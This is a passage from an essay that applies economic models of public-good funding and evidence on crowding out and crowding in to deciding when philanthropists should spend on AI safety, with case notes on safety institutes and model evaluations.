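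Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, analysed this situation as a game. The funders spend on a single public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it, whoever pays. Each funder has a fixed budget, earns interest on unspent money, and has a constant discount rate. The funders choose only when to spend. The benefit at each moment depends on everyone's total spending at that moment, with diminishing returns, so this is a model of yearly returns without a deadline.

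The paper's results are general. The figures below, which are not Trammell's, illustrate the case of logarithmic returns, with an impatient funder who discounts future benefits at 4 per cent and a patient one who discounts them at 0.5 per cent.

### One funder, and a giver who values only their own gifts

Each year, a single funder with logarithmic returns should spend a share of its remaining money equal to its discount rate. With $100 million, the impatient funder would spend about $4 million in the first year and the patient one about $500,000. The interest rate doesn't affect these shares, because it raises the reward for waiting and the amount available to spend later by the same proportion.

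That holds only for logarithmic returns. With a returns exponent η and an interest rate r, the share becomes (δ − ηr) ÷ (1 − η), where δ is the discount rate. At η = 0.3 and 5 per cent interest, the impatient funder should spend about 3.6 per cent a year, but the patient funder's share is negative. The patient funder has no best schedule, because it would always gain by waiting a little longer.

Two funders with the same discount rate produce the same total spending as one funder with their combined budget. It doesn't matter which of them pays in which year.

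Trammell next considers a funder who values only their own gifts, whatever the total, a motive economists call "warm glow". An impatient funder with this motive spends 4 per cent of its remaining money every year, regardless of what others give. The patient funder, who cares about the total, waits until those gifts have dwindled and then tops them up. It waits about 106 years if its budget is a tenth of the impatient funder's, and about 49 years if the budgets are equal. If its budget is ten times as large, it should start at once, because it has enough money to make the total match its own ideal schedule in every year.

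### When both funders commit at the same time

Now suppose both funders care about the total, and each commits to a full schedule without seeing the other's. In equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its own schedule. The impatient funder pays for everything up to some date, and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards.

The two funders split the years this way because one discounts later years more heavily than the other. For both to be willing to spend in the same two years, each would have to be indifferent between spending a dollar in the earlier year and spending that dollar plus interest in the later one. They can't both be indifferent if their discount rates differ, so the less patient funder pays for all the early years.

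The two budgets determine the handover date. Let S be the present value of yearly spending at the handover, meaning the sum a funder would need to set aside now to pay for it.

- The impatient funder's spending, in today's money, falls by δi a year until it reaches S at date T. Its whole budget is therefore Bi = S × (e^(δi·T) − 1) ÷ δi.
- The patient funder starts at S and lets its spending, in today's money, fall by δp a year for ever. Its whole budget is Bp = S ÷ δp.
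- Dividing one by the other and solving for T gives

T = (1/δi) × ln(1 + δi·Bi/(δp·Bp)).

Both funders must be spending S at the handover. If the impatient funder stopped at a higher level, it would gain by moving some money to just after the handover, when less is being spent. If the impatient funder stopped at a lower level, the patient funder would gain by starting sooner.

Suppose the impatient funder has a discount rate of 4 per cent a year and the patient funder has one of 0.5 per cent. A patient funder with a tenth of the impatient funder's budget then waits about 110 years before spending. If it starts with $10 million and earns 5 per cent a year, it has about $2.4 billion by then. A patient funder with ten times the impatient funder's budget waits about 15 years.

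Even a small difference in patience produces the split. If the two budgets are equal and the discount rates are 4 and 3.9 per cent, the impatient funder pays for everything in the first 18 years and the patient one pays for everything after that. This is why Trammell calls the usual assumption of a common discount rate a knife-edge. A difference this small changes who pays but hardly changes the total spent in any year. A larger difference matters more because it also moves the total away from what either funder would have chosen.

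### Why the result wastes money

An equilibrium is inefficient if another pair of schedules would suit both funders better. The equilibrium above is inefficient because the funders spend too little in the years around the handover. With budgets of $100 million and $10 million, the impatient funder is indifferent between spending its last dollar today and saving it, with interest, for the handover, but the patient funder values that dollar about 47 times as much at the handover as today. The patient funder is indifferent between spending a dollar at the handover and spending it, with interest, a century later, but the impatient funder would much rather have it spent at the handover. If each moved some money towards the handover, both would gain. Neither does so alone, because the benefit goes to the other.

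An efficient plan would mix both funders' money in most years. In the logarithmic case, total spending should be the sum of two parts, one shrinking at the impatient funder's rate and the other at the patient funder's. With equal budgets, an efficient plan can benefit the impatient funder as much as raising every year's total spending by 1.5 per cent would, and the patient funder as much as raising it by 1 per cent would. So the waste is quite small in this example. The funders have more to gain or lose from how the plan divides the benefit between them.

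### When the impatient funder commits first

In the next version, the impatient funder commits to a spending schedule, and the patient funder then chooses its best response. The impatient funder can now spend more in the early years and run out sooner, because it knows the patient funder will step in rather than leave the cause without money.

With equal budgets and the same rates, the handover moves from year 55 to year 37. Total spending then falls by more than half at the handover, because the patient funder starts at a much lower level. Moving first benefits the impatient funder as much as a 5 per cent rise in total spending every year would, and harms the patient funder as much as a cut of about 7 per cent would. This version too has only one equilibrium, which is again inefficient because both funders would prefer a smoother handover.

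Trammell's last version is a dynamic game, in which both funders can adjust their spending at any time in response to everything that has happened so far. The game has many equilibria. In the efficient ones, the two funders spend as though a single planner were maximising a weighted sum of their aims. An agreement to spend this way can hold without a contract if each funder expects the other to return to an inefficient schedule as soon as it sees a breach. However, the model does not guarantee that the funders will reach an efficient equilibrium.

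The impatient funder keeps some of its first-mover advantage in the dynamic game because it cannot recover money it has already spent. If it runs out early, the patient funder is the cause's only remaining source of support. The patient funder could threaten to leave the cause unfunded for the next eighteen years, but the threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt the patient funder too.

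Trammell compares how much good a small patient funder does by following its own discount rate with how much it does if it has to follow a higher one. The ratio grows without limit as the funder's share of the total budget shrinks. In one example, a patient funder has $10 million and an impatient one has $100 million. By its own standards, the patient funder does more than 40 times as much good if it waits as it does if it spends at 4 per cent a year alongside the impatient funder. With $1 million, it does about 300 times as much good by waiting.

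Those ratios depend on the assumptions that the cause will still need money a century from now and that, without the patient funder, almost nobody would be paying for it then. Trammell uses the result to defend donors who leave money in donor-advised funds and to argue that a legal minimum payout could do a lot of harm from a patient point of view.

### What a deadline does to the wait

A hazard rate adds the same amount to both funders' discount rates. At a hazard rate of 20 per cent (about an 18 per cent chance in any one year), discount rates of 4 and 0.5 per cent become 24 and 20.5 per cent. The higher rate is then less than a fifth above the lower one, instead of eight times as large.

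| Patient funder's budget | Wait without a deadline | Wait with a 20% hazard rate | Chance the deadline comes before the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the other's | 110 years | 11 years | 88% |
| Equal | 55 years | 3 years | 48% |
| Ten times the other's | 15 years | 6 months | 9% |

A small patient funder should still wait 11 years according to the formula, even though it will probably never get to spend its money. The risk is worth taking because the impatient funder is paying for work in the years when the deadline is most likely to come, and a dollar will be worth a lot in the unlikely case that the cause still needs it afterwards.

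Waiting gains very little, though. The funder with $10 million now does only about 6 per cent more good by waiting, compared with more than 40 times as much when there was no deadline. An error in any of the inputs could easily wipe out that advantage. Moving first also matters less, since with equal budgets it brings the handover forward by about four months, compared with 18 years when there is no deadline.

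A high hazard rate therefore doesn't change the order of spending, but it makes that order matter much less. Anyone who applies to AI safety the advice on patience from a model without a deadline should check for this effect first.

### Different timelines act like different discount rates

Two funders with the same time preference may still disagree about when the deadline will come, which has the same effect in the model as a difference in patience. Greenblatt's probability of 29 per cent for the four years from 2029 to 2032 is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 8.6 per cent a year. The 6 per cent from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is equivalent to about 1.5 per cent a year. If two funders hold these views and have equal budgets and no time preference, the one with short timelines should pay for the first 22 years and the one with long timelines for everything later.

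However, disagreeing about facts is different from having different preferences. The funder with short timelines thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the deadline will come before the handover, in which case the other funder's money will never be used. The funder with long timelines puts this chance at 29 per cent. At least one of them is wrong, and a plan that suits both is partly a bet between them. If AI progress stalls for several years, the funder with short timelines may lower its hazard rate, decide that it has spent too fast and want to save what is left. A funder who simply cares less about the future would have no reason to change its plan in response to such evidence.

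The word "patient" also obscures other disagreements. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* points out that some people are patient because they doubt that AI will matter much soon, and others because of a view about the quality of AI projects. The two groups may agree that current spending is too high and still want very different spending later. The essay recommends naming the belief instead of calling it patience. A modeller would therefore put timelines into the hazard rate and changes in project quality into the value of a dollar in each year, and use the time preference only for what is left. A single discount rate for each funder would combine all three, and nobody could then tell which of them new evidence should change.

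### Late entrants are not necessarily patient

The late entrants are usually not like Trammell's patient funder, even though both spend late. Many of the Anthropic shareholders cannot sell their shares yet, and a government may not spend on a risk until something has alarmed it. Such funders may be very impatient once they have both the money and a reason to spend it. The early funder, who has known about the problem for years, may well be more patient than they are.

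This can reverse the order of spending. In Trammell's model, the impatient funder has all its money from the start, so, interest aside, its spending is highest at first and then falls. The patient funder therefore has a reason to wait. Early funders of AI safety, however, expect governments and AI companies to spend little now and much more in a few years.

Suppose others now spend $5 million a year on a problem. In three years a late entrant arrives with $100 million, a discount rate of 4 per cent and a 20 per cent hazard rate, and spends about $24 million in its first year. A patient early funder with $10 million faces the same hazard rate. If it spends everything over the first three years, the yearly total rises to about $8.3 million. Even the last dollar it spends in that period achieves nearly three times as much as a dollar spent in the late entrant's first year, before any allowance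 for the deadline. Earning 5 per cent interest for three years would offset only a small part of this difference.

The patient funder could also wait until the late entrant has spent down its money, but at these rates a saved dollar would take about 60 years to become as valuable as the first dollar spent today. The patient funder should therefore spend first, which is the reverse of what it should do if both funders had their money from the start.

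As a general principle, each funder should still look for years in which others spend little relative to how much those years matter. But the impatient funder no longer has a first-mover advantage, because it can't move first without money. If any funder has that advantage, it is the early one, which can spend everything before the late entrant arrives and leave the late entrant to cover all the later years.

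A late entrant can sometimes act earlier by borrowing or by persuading someone else to spend in advance. For example, Coefficient Giving argues for spending on behalf of shareholders who cannot sell yet. If such arrangements work well, late entrants behave more as though they had their money from the start, which weakens the case for the early funder to go first.

### Research accumulates towards one deadline

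The public good in Trammell's model has to be paid for again every year, as a hospital's running costs do, whereas safety research is more like a stock that builds up until the deadline.

Under pooled returns, work done now counts whenever the deadline comes. So if a funder's hazard rate and time preference add up to more than its return on savings, it should spend everything now, whatever the other funders plan to do.

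This removes the handover in the example with a 20 per cent hazard rate. The combined rates of 24 and 20.5 per cent are both above a return of 5 per cent, and even above a return of 20 per cent, so both funders should spend at once. A patient funder with a tenth of the other's budget should no longer wait 11 years. Since both funders want the same thing, no money is wasted and neither gains by moving first.

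A gap between the two funders remains if the return on savings lies between their combined rates. Take the two funders whose hazard rates are 8.6 and 1.5 per cent, and suppose savings earn 5 per cent. The one with short timelines should spend everything now, and would do so even if the other didn't exist. With logarithmic returns, the funder with long timelines should wait until

T = (1/r) × ln((r − δp)·Bi/(δp·Bp)),

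which is about 16 years if their budgets are equal. The order survives here, and so does some of the inefficiency, because both could still gain if the patient funder spent slightly sooner and the impatient one held a little back. At a return of 20 per cent, both combined rates are below the return, so even the funder with short timelines has a reason to save.

Real research lies somewhere between a stock and a yearly service. More of Trammell's analysis applies to work that is closer to a yearly service, such as monitoring new AI models, than to work that is closer to a stock, such as a mathematical result about how to verify an AI system's behaviour.

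With a single deadline, patience is also a reason to give more, but not to give later. If safe AI brings a lasting benefit, a funder with a discount rate of 4 per cent values it at 25 times one year's benefit, and a funder with a rate of 0.5 per cent values it at 200 times. The patient funder should therefore be willing to give eight times as much to secure it. That factor is the same whether the work is done in 2027 or 2030, as long as either year is in time.

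Trammell's advice during the coronavirus pandemic fits this distinction. According to the notes to his 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020), he expected most of the damage to fall within a few years, and he thought governments and impatient donors were happy to spend on a crisis of that kind. He advised patient donors to wait until they were richer, or until a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects came along. A permanent disaster from AI would have such effects, so someone who accepts his general case for patience could still spend on AI safety now.

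### Public budgets can change size

Fixed budgets make the game easier to solve, because funders can move money between years but cannot change one another's total budgets. However, ministers can raise a government's safety budget after an accident, cut it after an election, or do either in response to what private funders have already paid for.

If the government's plans don't depend on the early funder, the model needs only a small change. Many public bodies lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the year, so they cannot save it. A modeller can then treat the government much like the warm-glow giver, whose schedule stays the same whatever others do, and let the early funder plan around the government's spending. The patient funder should wait if the public budget is falling, but should probably spend before the rise if the budget is growing, as most early funders expect.

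If the government does respond to early work, the formula for the handover no longer applies. A patient funder who waits loses public money for the field if early work would have attracted it, but is right to wait if early work would have displaced it. The efficiency claims also fail, because they compare ways of dividing a fixed sum over time, and here the sum depends on what the early funder does. The two discount rates don't determine the government's response, so a modeller has to estimate it separately.

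### Projects that pay only when finished

Some work has no value until it is complete. A system for checking whether countries comply with an AI treaty may be useless if it covers only half the relevant data centres. Half of an annual research budget, by contrast, still buys some research.

Bhattacharya, Tokovenko and Sardana (2017), in *Heterogeneity, impatience, and dynamic private provision of a discrete public good*, modelled a project of this kind with patient and impatient contributors. Each contributor bases the size of their gift on how much the project has already raised. If people give more as the total grows, their contributions are strategic complements over time, since a gift today encourages more giving later. If they give less, their contributions are strategic substitutes, and an early gift partly replaces later ones.

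In the paper's model, when the two groups are about equally patient, contributions are complements, meaning that each person's contribution encourages everyone else to give more. Once the difference in patience passes a threshold, the impatient contributors give less as the project progresses, while the patient ones give more. Adding patient contributors makes the impatient ones even more inclined to leave the work to others.

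The central results were wrong. Zhang and Zou (2025), in *Corrigendum*, showed that the paper's formula for the equilibrium was incorrect, and that contributions do not change in a straight line with the total already raised. They also reversed two of the conclusions:

| A large difference in patience | 2017 paper | 2025 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives less as the project nears completion | Impatient contributors | Patient contributors |
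| Effect of a larger difference on the completion date | Later | Earlier |

The corrected result makes intuitive sense. When completion is far off, an impatient contributor hardly values it and has little reason to give. Near completion, the impatient contributor is eager to get the benefit soon, so a patient one can hold back and let the other finish the project.

For a funder, this nearly reverses Trammell's order. Patient funders support a yearly service after the impatient funders' money has run out, but they fund relatively more of the early work on a project that brings benefits only when it is complete. The model gives some support to an early funder who wants to start something that impatient late entrants will finish, provided the late entrants care about the same project and can see how far it has come. The project also needs a clear finishing point, which most safety research doesn't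 have.

The uncorrected claim still appears elsewhere, for instance in Bhattacharya's (2018) lecture slides, *Asymmetric Agents and Dynamic Contributions to Public Goods*. The claim about adding patient contributors came from the same faulty solution, so it should be derived again before anyone relies on it. The mistake is a warning about this whole class of models, because it went uncorrected for eight years in a journal that specialises in the subject. It also concerned which group gives less, which a funder would want to know.

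### Whether people make these trades

Efficient equilibria require trust, because one side gives something up now for a benefit later. Long property leases make a similar trade possible. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that a hundred-year lease costs about 90 per cent as much as owning the land outright, so someone willing to wait a century can buy the land from then on for about a tenth of its price. But courts enforce leases, and funders rarely have enforceable contracts with one another.

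Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested whether people make such trades without a contract. They recruited 204 participants at Princeton, who played a repeated game in pairs. In each round, the players could coordinate on either of two outcomes. One paid 6 points to one player and 1 to the other, and the second paid the reverse. If they failed to coordinate, both got nothing.

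The experimenters made some players more patient than others by giving them different chances of staying in the game after each round. A player's chance was the same every round, and points from later rounds counted only if the player was still in. Someone with a 30 per cent chance of continuing should care mostly about the first round or two, and someone with a 90 per cent chance about many more. The chance of dropping out works like a hazard rate. Each pair could chat freely before the game but not during it. Everyone played ten games with randomly drawn partners, and the results below come from the last five.

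| Chances of continuing | Players took turns | One player got the high payoff first, the other from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 53% | 19% |
| 90% and 90% | 91% | 0% |
| 40% and 30% | 39% | 22% |
| 90% and 30% | 1% | 93% |

When patience differed a lot, nearly every pair made the trade. The impatient player took the high payoff in the first two or three rounds, and the patient player took it in every later round. Two rounds would have been the most efficient, but 70 per cent of the pairs who traded chose three.

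The trade was so popular because both players can expect more from it than from taking turns. If they take turns and the impatient player goes first, the impatient player can expect about 6.9 points and the patient one about 33.7. If the impatient player instead gets the high payoff in the first two rounds only, the impatient player can expect 7.9 points and the patient one 50.5. A third round raises the impatient player's total to about 8.4 and lowers the patient player's to about 46.5, which is still much more than the patient player would get by taking turns.

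Even a small difference in patience helped. When both players had a 30 per cent chance of continuing, a tenth of the conversations ended without agreement, because both wanted to go first. When one player's chance was 40 per cent and the other's was 30, more than 99 per cent ended in agreement and coordination failures were much rarer. The difference in patience made it obvious who should go first. Agreements mostly held. Agranov and colleagues saw no one break an agreement to trade when the chances were 90 and 30 per cent. In the two groups where both players were impatient, there were 14 pairs in which a player broke an agreement to take turns within two rounds, and in 11 of them the partner retaliated in the next round.

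This is encouraging for the efficient equilibria of Trammell's dynamic game, but the experiment differs from philanthropy in ways that probably made cooperation easier. The players had no budgets to save or run down. They played in pairs, talked beforehand and could see every move, and the stakes were about $24 a person. Most importantly, they knew each other's chances of continuing. A funder who waits for a late entrant to spend first, or spends early in the hope that the entrant will take over, has to guess whether the entrant is patient, and may not yet know who it will be.

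## Checking whether early spending attracts or displaces later spending

Most of the calculations so far treat the late entrant's budget as a forecast that early funders can't change. If a government looks at what already exists before it decides what to spend, the value of an early dollar has a second part:

value of an early dollar = its direct value + (change in later spending) × (value of a later dollar)

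Suppose an early dollar does as much good directly as five later ones, which is about what the earlier formula gives if others' spending rises tenfold and η is 0.3. If that early dollar also leads a government to spend 50 cents less later, it is worth 4.5 later dollars in total, and if it leads the government to spend three dollars more, it is worth 8.

In this example, a dollar spent early does worse than a dollar saved and spent later only if the early dollar displaces more than four later dollars, ignoring interest. It does net harm only if it displaces more than five. Under the standard theory of displacement, an early dollar displaces at most about one later dollar, which is too little to reverse the choice.

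Displacement matters much more when early work has a smaller advantage. The table assumes that savings earn 20 per cent while the funder waits and that a later gift would not change what others spend.

| Effect of $1 spent early on later spending | Direct value at which spending early wins, in later dollars | Growth in others' spending needed at η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Displaces $1.00 | 2.20 | 208% |
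| Displaces 50 cents | 1.70 | 113% |
| None | 1.20 | 30% |
| Attracts 50 cents | 0.70 | None, even if it falls by 40% |

Most of the difference disappears if a later gift would also displace public money. If each dollar displaces 50 cents in either year, an early dollar needs a direct value of only 1.10 later dollars. The timing decision therefore depends on whether early gifts displace more than late ones.

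Early work can also change how much good later money does. If late entrants will spend $1 billion and a $10 million training programme makes all of it 1 per cent more productive, the programme adds the equivalent of $10 million in later spending, or one later dollar per early dollar. This effect should be counted even if the late entrants' budget doesn't change.

### Givers who offset one another

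The classic argument for displacement assumes that people pay for the same thing and care only about the total. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that a small transfer of wealth among such givers leaves the total unchanged.

Suppose two funders have $90 million each, and each gives to a cause until their combined donations equal what that funder has left for other purposes. Each gives $30 million and keeps $60 million, so the cause receives $60 million. If $20 million moves from the first funder to the second before they give, the first gives $10 million, the second gives $50 million, and the cause still receives $60 million.

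An extra gift can displace less money than a transfer between funders does. If the first funder gives $40 million instead of $30 million, the second cuts its gift from $30 million to $25 million. The extra $10 million displaces only $5 million because the second funder splits the saving between the cause and its other uses for money. The second funder cuts its gift by the full amount only if it has a fixed target for the total, or if the extra money was taken from its own budget.

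The original result requires that the transfer be among people who already give and that nobody lose more than they were giving (reviewed in Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*). In the example, moving $40 million instead of $20 million makes the first funder stop giving, and the total rises to $65 million.

A government that does not yet fund safety work has no spending to cut this year. Early work can displace only its later spending, and only if that work still meets part of the need by then. This is likely under pooled returns. Under yearly returns, last year's monitoring of AI models does nothing to meet this year's need for monitoring, so the government has little reason to spend less. Displacement is therefore most likely under pooled returns, where the case for acting early is already weakest.

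The model also implies that small funders should stop giving once a very rich one arrives. A late entrant with $1 billion and the same preferences would give $500 million, and a funder with $90 million would then give nothing. Faias and colleagues cite a similar result, that only the richest gives when there are many potential givers.

The theory may not describe real governments. In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, Heutel (2009) models a benevolent government that offsets a private gift exactly by cutting that donor's taxes by the same amount. Tax offices do not do this, and Heutel considers the assumption of a benevolent government dubious. Displacement can be smaller if officials have other aims, or if donors value their own gifts as well as total funding.

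### Work that needs a minimum size

Early money can attract later money if a project is useless below a certain size. In a 1998 model of charitable fundraising, James Andreoni explained why "seed money" can matter so much in that case. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $10 million, and each of four donors would pay up to $3 million to open it. Together they would pay enough, but a donor gains nothing by giving $3 million if the other three give nothing, because the laboratory still won't open.

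Suppose a laboratory costs $10 million. If an early gift covers $5 million, no single later donor would fill the remaining gap, but if it covers $7.5 million, any one of them would pay the last $2.5 million. Although the larger gift attracts only 33 cents of later money per dollar, there might be no laboratory without it.

The result changes if one of the later funders is a government that would have paid the whole $10 million. The early $7.5 million then attracts no further money and displaces $7.5 million of government spending. Seed money therefore seems more useful when the later money will come from many medium-sized donors, such as Anthropic's employees, than when it will come from one very large public budget.

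Donors can also reach a threshold by giving in stages. Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews modelled this in 2000, with contributors who see only the running total. Each can give a little, see whether the total has grown as expected, and stop if it hasn't, so nobody risks much at any step. Such a group can complete projects that would fail if everyone had to give at once, provided they have a long time to contribute, similar preferences, and either patience or frequent chances to give. Early funders and governments may not have similar enough preferences.

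It also matters whether contributors can take their money back. *The Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2012) models people who build up a lasting public good over many periods. If they can withdraw what the group has built, many long-run outcomes are possible, some much worse than others. If they can't, and the good barely wears out, only the best of those outcomes is possible. A published research result is close to the second case, while a trained team is closer to the first because a company can hire its members away.

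Others can also take a gift as evidence that an organisation is good. In Heutel's version, the government knows more than private donors, so its grant acts as a signal. In AI safety, early funders probably know more than later ones. But if Berger is right that most new donors won't defer to existing organisations, few of them would follow such a signal.

### How governments respond to private money

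The best evidence would show what governments do after private funders have paid for something, but there is little of it. *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education* (Sav, 2012) studied more than 1,000 US public colleges and universities and found that each dollar of private giving displaced 83 cents of state funding on average. The figure was 71 cents at research universities, 87 cents at colleges that offer degrees up to the master's level, and $1.10 at two-year colleges.

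Other estimates for the same sector differ a lot. Sav compares the 83 cents with 45 cents in the 1960s and $1.07 in the 1980s, while *private giving crowding government funding*, which also covers public colleges, estimates 43 cents. States already pay for these institutions every year, so they can easily give a little less when donations rise. The nearest equivalent in AI safety would be a gift to a government's own safety institute. A grant to an independent laboratory should displace less government funding.

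Heutel looked for the same effect in the tax returns of almost 30,000 US charities over six years. Events that make a charity more popular can raise both private gifts and public grants, so he needed a variable that moves with gifts but doesn't directly affect grants. He used membership dues, which pay for benefits such as magazines. Most of his estimates imply that a dollar of gifts displaces between 30 cents and $1.90 of grants, but none of these is statistically distinguishable from zero. When he removed the observations with the largest gifts and grants, the estimates instead implied that gifts attract grants. These results give an early funder little reason to change their view about whether their spending will attract or displace later spending.

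Foreign aid offers a third comparison. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, report that each dollar of health aid to a government reduced that government's own health spending by 46 cents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 67 cents. Several researchers have challenged this finding. Two of them, Batniji and Bendavid, had retracted an earlier critique because of errors in their own statistics, but in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013) they still point out that governments' responses varied widely around the average. Some governments raised their health spending as aid increased. A study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand suggests that these countries spent more of their own money on HIV after donors did.

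Batniji and Bendavid suspect that the design of the aid explains part of the difference. Governments may be more likely to cut their own spending if aid is untargeted or pays for things they already bought, and less likely if it extends a programme. Batniji and Bendavid also ask where the displaced money goes. Money cut from a health ministry's budget may pay for clean water, in which case the aid has still done some good. In the accounting above, the "value of a later dollar" should therefore be the good it would do if spent on AI safety minus the good it does where it is spent instead. The same applies to money that early work attracts, since a government may take it from something else that was worth funding.

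Some donors try to prevent displacement by contract. One donor interviewed for *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal* requires the government to contribute at least 25 per cent of the amount the donor provides. Officials in Senegal still disagreed about whether aid had led the state to spend less. A funder with $10 million is very unlikely to get the US or British government to accept such terms.

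### How private money responds to governments

Economists have much more data on the reverse case, in which the government spends first. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) used the tax returns of 8,062 US charities from 1985 to 2002. A $1,000 government grant reduced private gifts to the charity by $727. Donors hardly reacted to the grant itself, and if anything gave $45 more. But charities cut their fundraising by $137, which cost them $772 in gifts.

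So almost all the displacement came from the recipient raising less money. The same could easily happen in AI safety, because an organisation with three years of funding from one foundation has less reason to spend its director's time on proposals to governments or new donors. An early funder can counter this, for instance by asking the organisation to keep raising money. Andreoni and Payne suggest a similar condition for public grants.

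Heutel's study also measures how government grants affect private gifts but, unlike Andreoni and Payne's, finds that grants attract them. Each dollar of grants brings in 15 to 30 cents of gifts, and the effect is stronger for newer charities, which donors know less about. Both studies use US charity tax returns and try to correct for events that move gifts and grants together. They differ in their statistical corrections and in which charities they include, since Andreoni and Payne dropped those that never reported fundraising costs. Because careful studies of thousands of charities disagree on whether grants attract or displace gifts, an early funder shouldn't trust a confident guess about how one government will respond to one grant.

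For research spending, the evidence for attraction is clearer. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied 26 industries across the OECD countries over 23 years, and a long-running sample of French firms. To estimate the effect of public spending, they used changes in military research budgets, which depend mostly on wars and politics and affect some industries far more than others. A 10 per cent rise in public research spending led to a 5 to 6 per cent rise in private research spending. In US aerospace in 2002, about $3.0 billion of military research funding led to an estimated $1.9 billion of private research spending, or 64 cents per dollar.

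Moretti and colleagues give three possible reasons why public spending can attract private spending. Public money may pay for laboratories and training that private projects can also use, it may produce knowledge that helps other firms, or it may help firms that can't borrow enough. The first two could apply to AI safety. For example, a company may be more willing to test its models for dangerous abilities if somebody else has already built the tests.

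The percentages for military research should not be applied directly to early funders. Suppose early funders spend $1 billion and late entrants will spend $10 billion. If 1 per cent more early spending raised later spending by about 0.5 per cent, an extra $10 million would attract about $50 million, or five dollars per dollar. Most of that effect comes from the assumption that late spending grows in proportion to early spending, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model. Military research also differs because its budgets are large compared with the private spending they affect, and the money usually goes to the same firms that then spend more.

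Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, measured private-sector patents rather than spending. They used quirks in how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks grant applications, which give some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million from the NIH led to a net gain of 2.3 patents. This is good evidence that firms build on public research, but it doesn't show that they spent more on their own research. It therefore supports the idea that early work makes later work more productive more strongly than the idea that early spending increases later spending.

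### When new money goes into pay

Late entrants may get less research for their money than expected. Goolsbee argues that government research spending raises scientists' pay, so the usual estimates of its effects may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. He found the largest pay rises in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Higher pay also reduces research at firms that receive no public money, because they hire from the same pool of scientists.

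If a forecast has overstated the value of a later dollar by 30 to 50 percent, an early dollar that seemed to be worth five later ones is worth 6.5 to 7.5, and attracting or displacing later money matters less than expected. Goolsbee's figures are for the whole US research workforce. The pool of experienced safety researchers is much smaller, so the overstatement could be larger for safety spending, at least until new people have trained.

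The NIH went through a surge in funding like the one early funders now expect. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, and then almost stopped growing. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009), which describes what followed, reports that the increase was 76 per cent after adjusting for general inflation and 66 per cent after adjusting for inflation in the cost of biomedical research.

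Much of the new money went to junior researchers on temporary contracts. Their numbers rose quickly, while the number of scientists leading their own projects barely changed. Experienced applicants had a 35 per cent success rate for the main individual grants both before and after the doubling, because applications rose as fast as awards. When the growth ended, their success rate fell to under 24 per cent by 2006, and many people trained during the boom had few independent posts to compete for.

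Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear sign that the funding increase had accelerated scientific output, though they note that nobody knows what would have happened without it. They think a slower increase would have achieved more. Opening five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one, so a field that grows gradually wastes less in reaching the same size.

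An early funder can't control how fast governments spend, but it can affect how many people are ready to lead projects when the money arrives. If a later funder's $1 billion would otherwise pay mainly for assistants with too few supervisors, training supervisors beforehand could be worth more than any research those supervisors finish in the meantime.

### What has happened in AI safety

People or methods clearly moved from several early projects to later work funded by governments or companies. For example, Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit supported by donations, in 2021. Its evaluations team, which later became METR, tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. In April 2024, Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's new AI Safety Institute.

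The British case has more useful dates. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which is now the AI Security Institute. By September the taskforce had partnered with Christiano's evaluations team. The partnership can't have caused the original budget, which came first. Earlier work by the same researchers might have influenced the budget, but so might ChatGPT, which came out five months before the announcement. Andreoni and Payne warn about this problem, giving the example of a natural disaster that raises both private gifts and public grants without either causing the other.

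Japan and South Korea also set up AI safety institutes in 2024, although philanthropists had paid for much less early safety research there. That suggests some public spending would have happened without early philanthropic funding. The evidence isn't decisive, because both countries were partly following Britain's example, which early researchers may have helped to create.

Early work seems more likely to have changed what governments bought than how much they spent. Without people who already knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities, the taskforce would have had to spend part of its first year working out what to test. If early work doubled the good done by 5 per cent of the £100 million, it added the equivalent of £5 million. That could easily exceed the cost of a small research team, even if the team had no effect on the size of the budget.

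Influence on companies is a little easier to trace. In 2023 the evaluations team promoted the idea that a developer should state in advance which test results would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind that September, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. The idea is specific enough that they are unlikely to have all reached it separately. But Anthropic's founders already cared about these risks, and a promise to publish a policy doesn't show how much any company then spent on safety.

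People also move out of government. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously chief scientist at the British institute. If he would otherwise have stayed there, part of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution paid for work that taxpayers were already funding. This isn't necessarily a loss, because the institute may find someone just as good and Irving may achieve more outside government. But counting only the people who moved from nonprofits into government would overstate how much early spending attracts later spending.

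A more convincing test would use decisions that officials made for reasons unrelated to AI news. Researchers could compare the later budgets of two similar agencies that had the same chance to set up a safety team, where only one had received staff from a privately funded fellowship. They could also compare a draft budget from before a pilot project with the final budget after it. Funders of such projects could ask officials at the time what they would have done without them, instead of trying to reconstruct this years later.

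### Estimating the response to one grant

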